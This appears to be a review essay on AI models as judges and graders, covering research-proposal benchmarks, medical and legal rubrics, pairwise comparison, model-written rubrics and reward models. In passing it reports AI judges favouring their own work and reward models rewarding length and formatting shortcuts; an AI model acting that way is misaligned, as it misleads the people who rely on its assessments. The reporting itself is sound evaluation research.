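As in HealthBench, a judge could agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. If two equally accurate researchers made independent mistakes, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. A judge that always identified the better proposal would then agree with each researcher about 87% of the time.

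Some AI judges were more accurate when they had the same generic rubric as the researchers. Accuracy rose from 46% to 60% for Fable 5 and from 40% to 55% for Opus 4.8, while three other models gained five points or less. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences to the rubric had mixed effects, with Kimi K3 reaching 66% and Opus 5 falling to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often learned shortcuts from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

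The models also failed to follow the rubric's instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that how well each one answered it had decided the verdict. Removing the question from the judge's prompt raised accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs and 60% overall, which implies that it got only about a quarter of these 18 right. A judge that does much worse than chance is probably applying a consistent standard that differs from the experts'. The 17-point improvement suggests that a developer may be able to correct this by changing the prompt.

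With more reasoning, Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. But general ability was a poor predictor of scores. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

### Peer review and self-preference

Peer reviewers make a similar judgment about finished papers, and AI systems that do this work could be too lenient. *rTaste* (2026), which covers judgment in the early stages of research, cites a study by Ho and colleagues in which language models assessing the soundness of proposals were strongly biased toward approval. A journal could correct for that bias by accepting only the papers an AI reviewer rates highest, but this would work only if the AI ranked papers well. That is hard to show because human reviewers agree so little with one another.

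*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) has ten models rate how innovative papers in six disciplines are, and compares their ratings with an index calculated from bibliographic data instead of with human reviews. Most models did better when they had tools for looking up such data. This improvement is weak evidence of scientific judgment, because the tools supply the same kind of information as the index. A model could do well by learning which papers attract attention, without being able to tell whether an experiment is sound.

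AI systems may also have to assess their own work, which is often not good enough to use unchecked. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its employees' jobs and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met the employee standard.

An example from the previous round shows how a model can misjudge its own research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge asked only whether the report is clear and complete could easily miss this mistake, but one given a criterion such as "rules out faults in the set-up"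 would know to look for it.

AI judges may also favour their own work. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased in this way and could be more so, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). This bias can't explain the poor results on *TASTE*, however, because Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair.

### Whether better problem-solvers are better judges

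A model that can solve a problem can check someone else's answer against its own. Astra solved the physics problems correctly without needing the experts' answer key, and its answers exposed errors in the key. The open-weight model GLM 5.3, with the same web access, solved only 21 of the 50 problems, so it would need the key far more often as a judge.

A weaker model acting as a judge would probably accept errors in another system's answer that it also makes in its own solutions. On a problem about black holes in four-dimensional spacetime, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case without adapting them. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert.

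For research proposals, the ability to do research seems much less closely tied to the ability to judge it. Opus 4.8 scored 55% on *TASTE*, which is within the range of chance. Yet in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built from the same model outperformed 28 experienced researchers at devising training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The researchers had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve the agents' results.

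In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) found a similar strength in the newer Claude Opus 5.5. The model designed experiments for eight AI research tasks and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The estimate is uncertain, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval (1.15 to 4.37) is better than the best human attempts.

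Feedback may explain much of the contrast. The agents in both studies could run an experiment and adjust to the result, whereas a judge of proposals has to predict what will work. An agent that often picks poor ideas can still succeed if it tests many ideas quickly and drops the failures. Research groups whose experiments each take months can't do this, so they most need a good judge of proposals.

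Chen and colleagues measured success by whether a method worked, while *TASTE* measures it by agreement with researchers' opinions. A model could disagree with the researchers and still be right about which of two proposals would produce the better result. Carrying out both proposals for a sample of pairs would test the judgment of both the model and the researchers.

As models improve, developers will probably need experts less to write answer keys and more to settle cases where a strong model's answer contradicts the key. They can't assume that the same improvement makes a model better at choosing research, so they will need to compare each new model's choices with those of experts. Collecting expert judgments is slow. In *TASTE*, four researchers each spent two and a half hours on every five questions, a total of 90 hours for 92 usable pairs.

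## Experiments that change the grading method and keep the judge

In medicine and law, experiments that have one model grade the same answers with and without a rubric mostly favour expert-written criteria. The main exception is a study in which practising lawyers ranked legal documents much better by comparing them in pairs than by scoring them with a rubric.

### Generic and specific criteria in medicine

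Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested how specific the criteria have to be. Small judges from the open-weight Qwen family scored a good and a bad answer to the same HealthBench question, and a judge was right if it gave the good answer the higher score. Each judge worked in four ways:

- with no rubric, giving each answer a single score
- with five generic criteria: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following
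- with criteria that HealthBench shares among many questions
- with the criteria that physicians had written for that question

The judges were consistently most accurate with the question-specific criteria. The shared criteria also worked better than no rubric. The judges often rated both answers as meeting the broader criteria, which produced many ties.

One HealthBench question shows what a specific criterion can add. A woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric deducts 10 points from a reply that recommends the McRoberts manoeuvre, in which helpers press the mother's thighs back towards her abdomen to free the baby's shoulder. The physicians deducted points because a woman in labour cannot do this to herself. Doctors do use the manoeuvre, so a judge with only a generic accuracy criterion might well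 give credit for it.

The size of the benefit is less certain, because the bad answers were artificial. The good answers came from physicians. For the bad ones, Dhole had a Qwen model answer each question while following criteria written for other, randomly chosen questions. A reply about a baby's fever might dwell on points that belong in a reply about blood thinners. Such a reply is easy to catch with question-specific criteria, but real chatbots usually stay on topic and make subtler mistakes. The judges were also Qwen models, so they may have been biased toward the style of the bad answers, and more so when they had no rubric.

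Some of the benefit may come from having more criteria, whatever expertise they contain, because answers tie less often. If a judge ticked equally weighted criteria at random, two answers would tie 25% of the time with five criteria and 17% with 11, the median number for a HealthBench conversation. Comparing 11 generic criteria with 11 specific ones would show how much the physicians' knowledge contributes.

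### Law exams with and without the examiner's materials

*GradeLegal* (2026) tested 27 models as graders of German legal case solutions, adding a sample solution and a point scheme to the prompt. The 71 take-home solutions in criminal law came from one earlier study, and the 16 answers in public law came from another, the Munich experiment on point schemes. The table combines *GradeLegal*'s best results with figures from Nagl's survey for judges given neither a sample solution nor a point scheme. It reports agreement with the human grades as quadratic weighted kappa.

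| What the judge had | Criminal law | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Sample solution and point scheme | 0.60 | 0.91 |

Nagl reports that the point scheme raised GPT-5's agreement more than the sample solution did, and that using both raised it most. GPT-5 may therefore have needed guidance on the examiner's priorities more than on the law itself.

The kappa of 0.91 in public law is as high as the agreement between the instructor and the assistants who graded the same exam. But it is the best result from 27 models on only 16 answers, so luck probably helped. Even for a single model chosen in advance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.75 to 0.97, if kappa behaves like a correlation here.

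*GradeLegal* takes the lower figure in criminal law as a sign that those answers are harder to grade, but inconsistent human grades could also lower it. If the criminal-law grades were only as reliable as those of a single *BenGER* reviewer, even a judge that always gave the ideal grade would correlate with them at only √0.63 ≈ 0.79.

Models have also become better at grading the criminal-law answers without a sample solution or rubric. Wendlinger and colleagues, who first used these answers, gave open-weight models only a few examples to grade from. According to Nagl, the correlations with the research assistants' grades were near zero or negative. The 0.31 in *GradeLegal* is clearly better, although it comes from different prompts and a different statistic. Adding the examiner's materials nearly doubled that figure.

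Those materials do not help every model. GPT-5.1's agreement fell when it received the same additions that had helped GPT-5. A developer who switches to a new version of a judge therefore has to retest whether the rubric helps, even if the rubric and exam are the same.

In *GradeLegal*, combining several models raised agreement by up to 0.15 over the best model in the group, so a typical panel would probably gain less. Rao and Callison-Burch found no reliable gain of this kind when they took the median verdict of their panels.

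*Grading Machines*, by Cope and colleagues, compared AI grades with professors' grades on four US law-school finals, in contracts, civil procedure, torts and corporations. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, the idea grew out of a contracts exam that the law professor Eric Posner ran through ChatGPT after releasing the grades. He gave the model little guidance, but its grades correlated very highly with his own.

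In Nagl, GPT-5 graded 205 student answers. The correlation between its grades and the professor's ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across the exams with an open prompt, and from 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric.

The lowest correlation without a rubric is no higher than the 0.68 that answer length and admission test scores reached in Klein and Hart's study. With the rubric, GPT-5's correlation was above 0.68 on every exam.

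However, the rubric and the grades came from the same professor, so the judge received that professor's priorities along with the law. Some of the gain may reflect personal preferences that a colleague would not share. That is not a problem for a professor who wants help applying a standard consistently, but it weakens the evidence that the rubric made GPT-5 better at recognizing good legal analysis in general. Grades from a second professor would help separate the two effects, but the study had only one regraded question. On that question, the two human gradings were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, though the difference could be due to chance.

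### Whole rubrics and separate criteria

Checking one criterion at a time, as HealthBench's grader does, is easy to audit but not always more accurate than giving the judge the whole rubric at once. Cope and colleagues also had GPT-5 score each rubric element separately, which did not improve its agreement with the professors. Nagl reports that agreement was highest with the most detailed rubric, not the most detailed output. This finding is tentative because it rests on four exams.

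The research organization RAND ran a broader test. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had five models from OpenAI and Anthropic grade four sets of material that experts had already graded:

- 235 argumentative essays by school students
- 48 answers about specialized biology techniques
- attempts by AI agents to order DNA sequences through a supplier's software
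- 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, from a benchmark called HarmBench

The researchers measured the average gap between the judge's and the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale. Giving the judge the full rubric in a single prompt reduced this gap by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with a baseline judge.

The baseline judge had the same rubric but used a different model. No judge in the study worked without a rubric, so these figures do not show what a rubric adds. On the HarmBench replies, the baseline was Prometheus, an older open-weight model trained for grading. Its error was 34.6%, compared with 9.8% for GPT-4.1. On the DNA tasks, the baseline was the very small GPT-4.1 nano, with an error of 12.9%, compared with 3.8% for GPT-4.1.

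The study is more useful for comparing ways of presenting a rubric to the same model. For the essays and the HarmBench replies, a model split the original rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and software chose their weights. For the biology answers and the DNA tasks, the judge checked the items in separate calls, answering yes or no to each. The table shows errors averaged across the five judges.

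| Material | Whole rubric in one prompt | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 12.9% | 15.6% |
| HarmBench replies | 11.9% | 25.7% |
| Biology answers | 16.8% | 14.6% |
| DNA-ordering tasks | 5.8% | 9.2% |

Splitting the rubric hurt most on the HarmBench replies, where the main question is whether the chatbot complied with a harmful request. Dividing that question into nine parts probably produced middling scores even when the chatbot had clearly complied or refused.

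On the biology answers, grading each item separately helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Almost all of the average improvement came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. These answers had up to 22 items each, and Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to apply so many criteria at once. On the DNA tasks, all five models did worse when they graded items separately.

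These results suggest that splitting a rubric automatically is risky, but they are weaker evidence against HealthBench's method. HealthBench's physicians wrote each criterion to stand alone, whereas a model wrote the smaller criteria for essays and harmful replies. Having a model rewrite the whole rubric in more detail was also risky, and raised every judge's error on the HarmBench replies to at least 43%.

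Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology also used the rubrics to grade the biology answers, with an average error of 18.7%. GPT-4.1's error was 12.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant in the most cautious analysis. The assistants came fairly close to the biologists' scores on a highly specialized subject, which suggests that the rubric supplied much of the knowledge they lacked. Confirming this would take a second group of assistants grading without the rubric.

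### Lawyers comparing documents in pairs

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scores with pairwise choices on 30 tasks typical of large US law firms, such as drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for each task at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. Its instructions differed only in the level they requested for six qualities, including depth, precision, completeness and nuance.

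Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience graded the documents. For each task, a lawyer either scored one document from each level with an expert-written rubric or chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs. The researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments and compared the resulting order of the three levels with the intended order. Over the 30 tasks, the Spearman correlation averaged 0.908 for pairwise choices and 0.150 for rubric scores.

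The gap is much smaller for a single lawyer's judgment. Individual lawyers put the higher-level document first in 66.9% of pairwise comparisons and 54.2% of comparisons based on rubric scores, where guessing would give 50%. Pooling lawyers' judgments, which a benchmark can do but a client with one lawyer can't, magnifies this difference. Each pair of levels received about 17 pairwise choices per task. The majority of 17 independent lawyers would be right about 93% of the time if each were right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each were right 54.2% of the time.

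AI judges also recovered the order better with pairs. The table shows how often they put the higher-level document first.

| Grader | Pairwise choice | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.4 also agreed more with the lawyers when both compared pairs than when both used the rubric. The rank correlation between its ranking and theirs averaged 0.38 with pairs and 0.20 with the rubric.

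With the rubric, GPT-5.4's order was on average slightly the reverse of the intended one, with a correlation of −0.25. Deductions caused much of this. On average, GPT-5.4 awarded more points to the excellent documents than to the intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4), but it also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9). Without deductions, it would have ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. The rubrics deduct points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material, and the excellent documents had more room for such faults because they were about twice as long as the intermediate ones. GPT-5.4 may have deducted too much, or it may have found real faults in documents that the researchers had labelled excellent.

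The problem with the lawyers' rubrics was that their criteria rarely distinguished the documents. Deductions had little effect on the scores. In about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, both documents received the same points. The higher-level document earned more points than the one a level below in about 13% of comparisons and fewer in about 11%.

### The effect of length

The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so a grader that always chose the longer document would have beaten every lawyer and AI judge in this test. Claude Opus 4.8's 89.0% could reflect good legal judgment, a preference for length or both.

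To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers make 300 more judgments. Each lawyer saw the same excellent document as before, next to a longer version of the weaker one. The share of judgments favoring the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The researchers split the original preference into a part due to length, L, and a part due to other differences, Q. They assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

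0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these equations gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the excellent documents was associated with length. If the documents had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 63%). That is slightly above the 54.2% from rubric scores, although the rubric figure is not corrected for length and covers all three levels.

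Favoring longer documents may be reasonable, since a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and the rewritten documents may have gained useful analysis along with extra words. But the results by lawyers' experience give another reason to doubt that the intended order reflected legal quality. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher-level document 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. If the levels reflected quality, the most experienced lawyers should have recognized them at least as easily. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, so this pattern could be due to chance.

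Nagl raises a related objection, that prompting moved all six qualities together. Real answers tend to be mixed, and a rubric is useful for recording, for example, that an answer argues well but misses the decisive issue. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this with documents that were strong on some qualities and weaker on others. GPT-5.4 still did better comparing pairs (58%) than using the rubric (45%), but no lawyers graded these mixed documents.

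The researchers also didn't plant any legal errors, so their test measures how well graders recognize a more thorough document, not whether they notice a wrong deadline or a missing exception. In the example of the feverish baby, a pairwise judge might prefer the longer and more careful reply even if only that reply suggested ibuprofen. A stronger test would insert one serious error into otherwise similar documents of equal length and compare how often each method catches it.

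### Rankings, pass marks and reasons

Even a perfect ranking doesn't set a pass mark, because one candidate comes first however weak they all are. Nagl adds that a candidate's rank can change when other candidates join the group, even if the candidate's answer stays the same. German examiners must also give candidates the essential reasons for a grade, and a bare preference doesn't include any. Rubric scores show a candidate which points were missing, though they don't guarantee a correct grade.

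These objections matter much less for a leaderboard of AI systems, because developers mainly want to know which system is better and can pool many judgments. The results from *JUDGMENTBENCH* are a good reason to consider pairwise comparison for leaderboards, provided the developer checks that the winner isn't simply the system that writes the most.

Pairwise comparison also saves time when there are few documents. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to choose between two documents and 4.7 minutes to score one with a rubric. With three documents per task, either method takes three judgments, so pairwise comparison is much quicker. With ten documents, comparing every pair would take 45 judgments and about 86 minutes, while scoring each document would take about 47 minutes. A developer can skip some pairs, but the ranking then rests on fewer judgments. Even with more documents, though,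 pairwise comparison avoids the work of writing a rubric. Nagl reports that each item in *PLAWBENCH*, including its rubric, took about three hours of an expert's time.

A judge can also use a rubric while comparing two answers. Cope and colleagues tried this with the professor's rubric on real student answers to the law-school finals, and the comparisons did as well as direct grading with the rubric, but no better.

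Giving the judge graded examples is another way to show it the standard. *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance's benchmark of professional tasks, gives its judge examples of experts' grading along with a rubric for each task. In *TASTE*, adding examples helped one model and misled another, so examples need testing as much as rubrics do.

An examiner could combine these ideas by choosing an answer that barely passes and having the judge compare every other answer with it. Each comparison would give a pass or a fail instead of a rank. Nagl found no test of such comparisons in which the judge also gives a reason for each criterion. An expert would still have to decide which answer marks the boundary.

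## Rubrics written by models and rubrics written by experts

Instance rubrics improve most judges, but someone has to write a new one for every question. If a general model could write them, benchmark developers could do without experts. In tests so far, models write sensible criteria but often miss the ones that determine which answer is better.

### How a model drafts criteria

The simplest method is to give a model the question and ask for a checklist. For the parent of the feverish baby, a model would probably list urgent care, danger signs and plain language, because the question suggests them. It would include ibuprofen only if it predicted that mistake.

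Other methods give the model outside material to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) has a model search trusted medical websites and break what it finds into single facts. The model also works out what the user needs, including any missing details a doctor would ask for. It then drafts a rubric from these facts and needs and checks the draft for gaps. Dhole's *RubricRAG* instead retrieves rubrics that experts wrote for similar questions and shows them to the model as examples.

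A model can also compare a good answer with a bad one and write criteria that separate them, but someone has to know which answer is better. The model is more likely to write a criterion about ibuprofen if only one of the two answers recommends it.

Showing a model contrasting answers does not always help it write better criteria. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models propose criteria for tasks such as dialogue and summarization. Adding a good and a bad example raised the share of Llama 3.3's criteria that matched human ones from 73% to 94%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 86% to 68%. Each percentage is based on only about 20 criteria. The criteria were also generic ones, such as coherence, which are much easier to name than the right drug dose.

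### RubricBench: the same judges with three kinds of guidance

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested instance rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists.

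Seven judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote and with the human rubric. The table shows how often each judge picked the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
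| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The paper reports a "27% accuracy gap" between model-written and human rubrics, meaning 27 percentage points. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap is 27.3 points (85.3 − 58.0), a relative improvement of 47%. Across the seven judges, the gap ranges from 22 to 28 points. Most judges gained only two to seven points from writing their own rubric, though DeepSeek gained 19.

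Guessing would give 50%, so some judges did worse than chance without a rubric, probably because the longer or more polished answer misled them. Three scalar reward models scored between 47.1% and 50.3%. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested a newer one, Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored 61.0%, slightly better than any judge in the table did with its own rubric.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, since Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that models tend to misjudge. The benchmark also has no category for medicine or law, so it provides little evidence about either. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics make up 23.8% of the pairs, and most of the rest are general chat and coding. The results therefore show mainly that people are better than models at working out what a good answer to a request requires, which is only part of what a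 physician or lawyer adds.

### Why more computation did not help

Zhang and colleagues gave the models more computation for writing rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Having Gemini revise its rubric repeatedly also made almost no difference. Adding human criteria did raise Gemini's accuracy, from 75.4% with two per question to 85.3% with eight. Even with two, Gemini was more accurate than with any number of model-written rubrics tested.

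Sampling more rubric drafts helps if each draft misses something different, but it can't recover a criterion that every draft misses, just as a larger panel of judges can't remove an error that all its members share. Five rubric-writing methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced didn't match any human criterion. Some of the unmatched criteria may still be reasonable, but they can draw the judge's attention away from what matters.

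In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires asking for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards assuming a rate of 3% and penalizes asking for one. Checking the arithmetic more thoroughly would not correct this mistake. A medical rubric could fail in the same way by rewarding a confident answer about a child's dose when the parent never gave the child's weight.

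Even with human-written rubrics, the most accurate judge chose the wrong answer 14.7% of the time. In one case, a judge marked an answer as failing an essential criterion, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Having a program add up the points would prevent this particular error.

### Learning criteria from people's choices

Sun and colleagues closed almost the entire gap on *RubricBench*. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, learns from 36,591 pairs of answers for which people had marked a preference. A model proposes criteria that explain these preferences, and the method keeps a bank of about 1,000. It learns how much weight to give each criterion and which questions each one suits, then adds criteria for the pairs it still gets wrong. For a new question, it picks six criteria from the bank without seeing the answers.

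With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics the judge wrote itself. Accuracy was measured against people's verdicts, not just their rubrics, but those verdicts were general preferences rather than the judgments of physicians or lawyers.

The weights account for much of the improvement. Weighting the same six criteria equally lowered accuracy to 64.3%. The method therefore still depends on human judgment, which it gets from people's choices between answers instead of from written criteria. Adapting it to medicine would probably require physicians to make many such choices.

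The training pairs also came from HelpSteer3, one of the collections Zhang and colleagues used to build *RubricBench*. Sun and colleagues removed examples that shared long word sequences with the test, but the bank may still reflect preferences specific to that collection. On three other benchmarks, the judge averaged 87.2% with the learned rubrics and 87.0% with no rubric. These benchmarks left less room for improvement, but the judge's average fell to 78.5% when it used a rubric it had written itself. Developers should therefore test generated rubrics against using no rubric, as well as against each other.

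The learned and human rubrics had similar overall accuracy, but they led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the *RubricBench* pairs, and each was right on about half of those. On safety questions, the human rubrics were more accurate, at 92.5% against 83.8%.

### Criteria for medicine, finance, law and research

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, trained small models to write rubrics for expert fields without human preferences. For each question, the model drafts up to eight usable rubrics, and another model writes an answer to fit each draft. Every rubric then scores every answer. The main reward for rubric i is

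rᵢ = (1/m) × Σⱼ sᵢⱼ/Pⱼ

where m is the number of drafts, sᵢⱼ is the score that rubric j gives the answer written for rubric i, and Pⱼ is the most points rubric j can award. A draft does well if its answer also satisfies the other drafts.

This encourages broad coverage but can't reveal a criterion that all the drafts miss. If only one draft warned against ibuprofen, the others would give its answer no credit for leaving the drug out.

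The researchers tested the method on 700 questions from HealthBench, PRBench and a research benchmark. They ranked eight models' answers with the generated rubric and with the expert's, using the same AI judge for both. The rank correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.457 when the largest GenRubric model wrote the rubrics and 0.434 when GPT-5.2, a much larger general model, wrote them. GenRubric's rubrics were about twice as long, so part of its small lead may come from fewer ties.

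GenRubric's agreement was much lower, at 0.18, when the comparison included only the three answers the expert rubric ranked highest. Correlations usually fall when answers are closer in quality, but developers most need help telling those answers apart.

The 0.457 figure is hard to judge without a second expert's rubric for each question, because two physicians' rubrics might also rank the answers differently. Experts did not grade the answers in this test either, so it measures how well GenRubric imitates their rubrics rather than whether it predicts their verdicts.

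The retrieval method of Chen, Maiga and colleagues was tested in a similar way on 254 HealthBench conversations. Its rubrics covered 50.2% of the physicians' criteria, compared with 40.8% for GPT-4o working from the question alone and 4.2% for a generic rubric. Only 29% of the generated criteria had support in the physicians' rubrics. Removing the step that works out the user's needs lowered coverage by 14.6 percentage points, while removing the step that breaks the medical evidence into single facts lowered it by only 0.4.

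The researchers also had GPT-4.1 damage good answers in one clinically important way, such as removing a warning. A judge with the retrieval-based rubric scored the original higher in 38.2% of pairs, compared with 18.5% without a rubric. Nearly all the other pairs were ties, so the judge still missed most of the damage. The test can't show how close the method comes to expert grading, because it did not include the physicians' own rubrics and a model created the errors.

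In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) present a newer method that drafts five rubrics and refines the best one using answers from a strong and a weak model. They report 9% better alignment with expert rubrics than the best competing method. Rubricon removes any criterion that the strong model fails clearly more often than the weak one. This can remove a badly written criterion, but it could also remove one that catches a mistake typical of newer models.

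None of these studies compared model-written medical or legal rubrics with experts' own verdicts on answers. The closest test is *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), in which Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the criteria on which five AI judges disagreed most to make them clearer. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with human experts. On HealthBench, where the model rewrote five of the 34 shared criteria, macro F1 against the physicians' majority verdict fell by 0.023, a drop that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. However, the HealthBench experiment edited physicians' criteria rather than replacing them.

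### Predicting verdicts without reading the answers

Expert-written criteria can also produce misleading results if the judge's verdicts depend too little on the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict an AI judge's verdicts on HealthBench from the physicians' criteria alone, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, was 0.80 to 0.88 depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

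This does not prove that the judge ignored the answers. Suppose 90% of answers meet each criterion in one half of the rubric, such as using plain language, and only 10% meet each criterion in the other half, such as giving an exact dose. A classifier that could tell the two kinds of criteria apart would match a perfect judge 90% of the time without seeing the answers. HealthBench also has criteria that describe serious faults, and most answers probably don't have any particular one.

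The researchers therefore tested whether the judge's verdicts changed when they should. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge graded both answers correctly in only 37.7% of pairs and both incorrectly in 17.8%. When the researchers kept the answer the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

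These results are poor, but the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and old model, and current judges could do much better. Another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, and some of these may not have had the intended meaning despite manual checks.

A benchmark developer should still run such a test with expert rubrics. A judge could reach high agreement with physicians across many criteria partly by predicting which criteria answers usually meet. Comparing answers that meet a criterion with answers that violate it removes that advantage. In the example of the baby, the developer could add and remove the ibuprofen suggestion and check that only the verdict on that criterion changes.

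### The cost of writing and applying a rubric

If an expert needs three hours to write a rubric, rubrics for 1,000 questions would take 3,000 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. The medical retrieval method takes six model calls and about 43 seconds per question, so it could draft 1,000 rubrics in about 12 hours, even writing them one at a time.

Applying a finished rubric is much cheaper than writing one. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, it cost about $1.50 for one expert to score six models' answers to a question, or about $0.25 per answer. If an expert's time cost $20 an hour, three hours of writing would cost $60, about as much as scoring 240 answers. Replacing the human grader therefore saves little on a small, one-off test, but much more when a developer uses the same rubric to grade thousands of answers, which also spreads the cost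 of writing it.

A compromise is to have a model draft the rubric and an expert correct it. The survey by Chen, Han and colleagues describes several versions, including one in which experts revise each draft once and AI judges then apply it. The retrieval results show roughly how much work this would leave for the expert. If a physician would have written ten criteria, the draft would cover about five of them and contain around 17 in total. The physician would have to review the other 12, some of which might be useful additions, and think of the five that were missing. Deleting a poor criterion takes seconds, but to notice that the draft doesn't mention ibuprofen, the physician has to think through the case much as they would when writing a rubric from scratch.

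## Reward models and training against a judge

Developers also use judges to choose which of several answers to show a user, and to train models to write better ones. Both uses require a more reliable judge than grading a benchmark does, because they favour the answers that the judge overrates.

### Preferences without reasons

A scalar reward model learns from pairs of answers through a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry formula:

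loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Pairs that the model gets wrong therefore change it the most.

The training data record which answer was preferred, but not why. If a paediatrician prefers a reply that leaves out ibuprofen and is also longer, the reward model can reduce its loss either by penalizing ibuprofen or by favouring length. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models often pick up surface features such as length and formatting. More varied pairs can rule out some wrong explanations, but a developer still can't read the standard the model has learned or correct one part of it.

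### Tests of reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) made the test harder by using four answers, and models score much lower on it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) lists the 1,865 cases in *RewardBench 2* under six headings: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. None of these is specific to medicine, law or science, so a high score is weak evidence that a reward model can spot a dangerous dose.

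A high benchmark score may not predict good training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, a higher score on the first *RewardBench* correlated with worse results after training.

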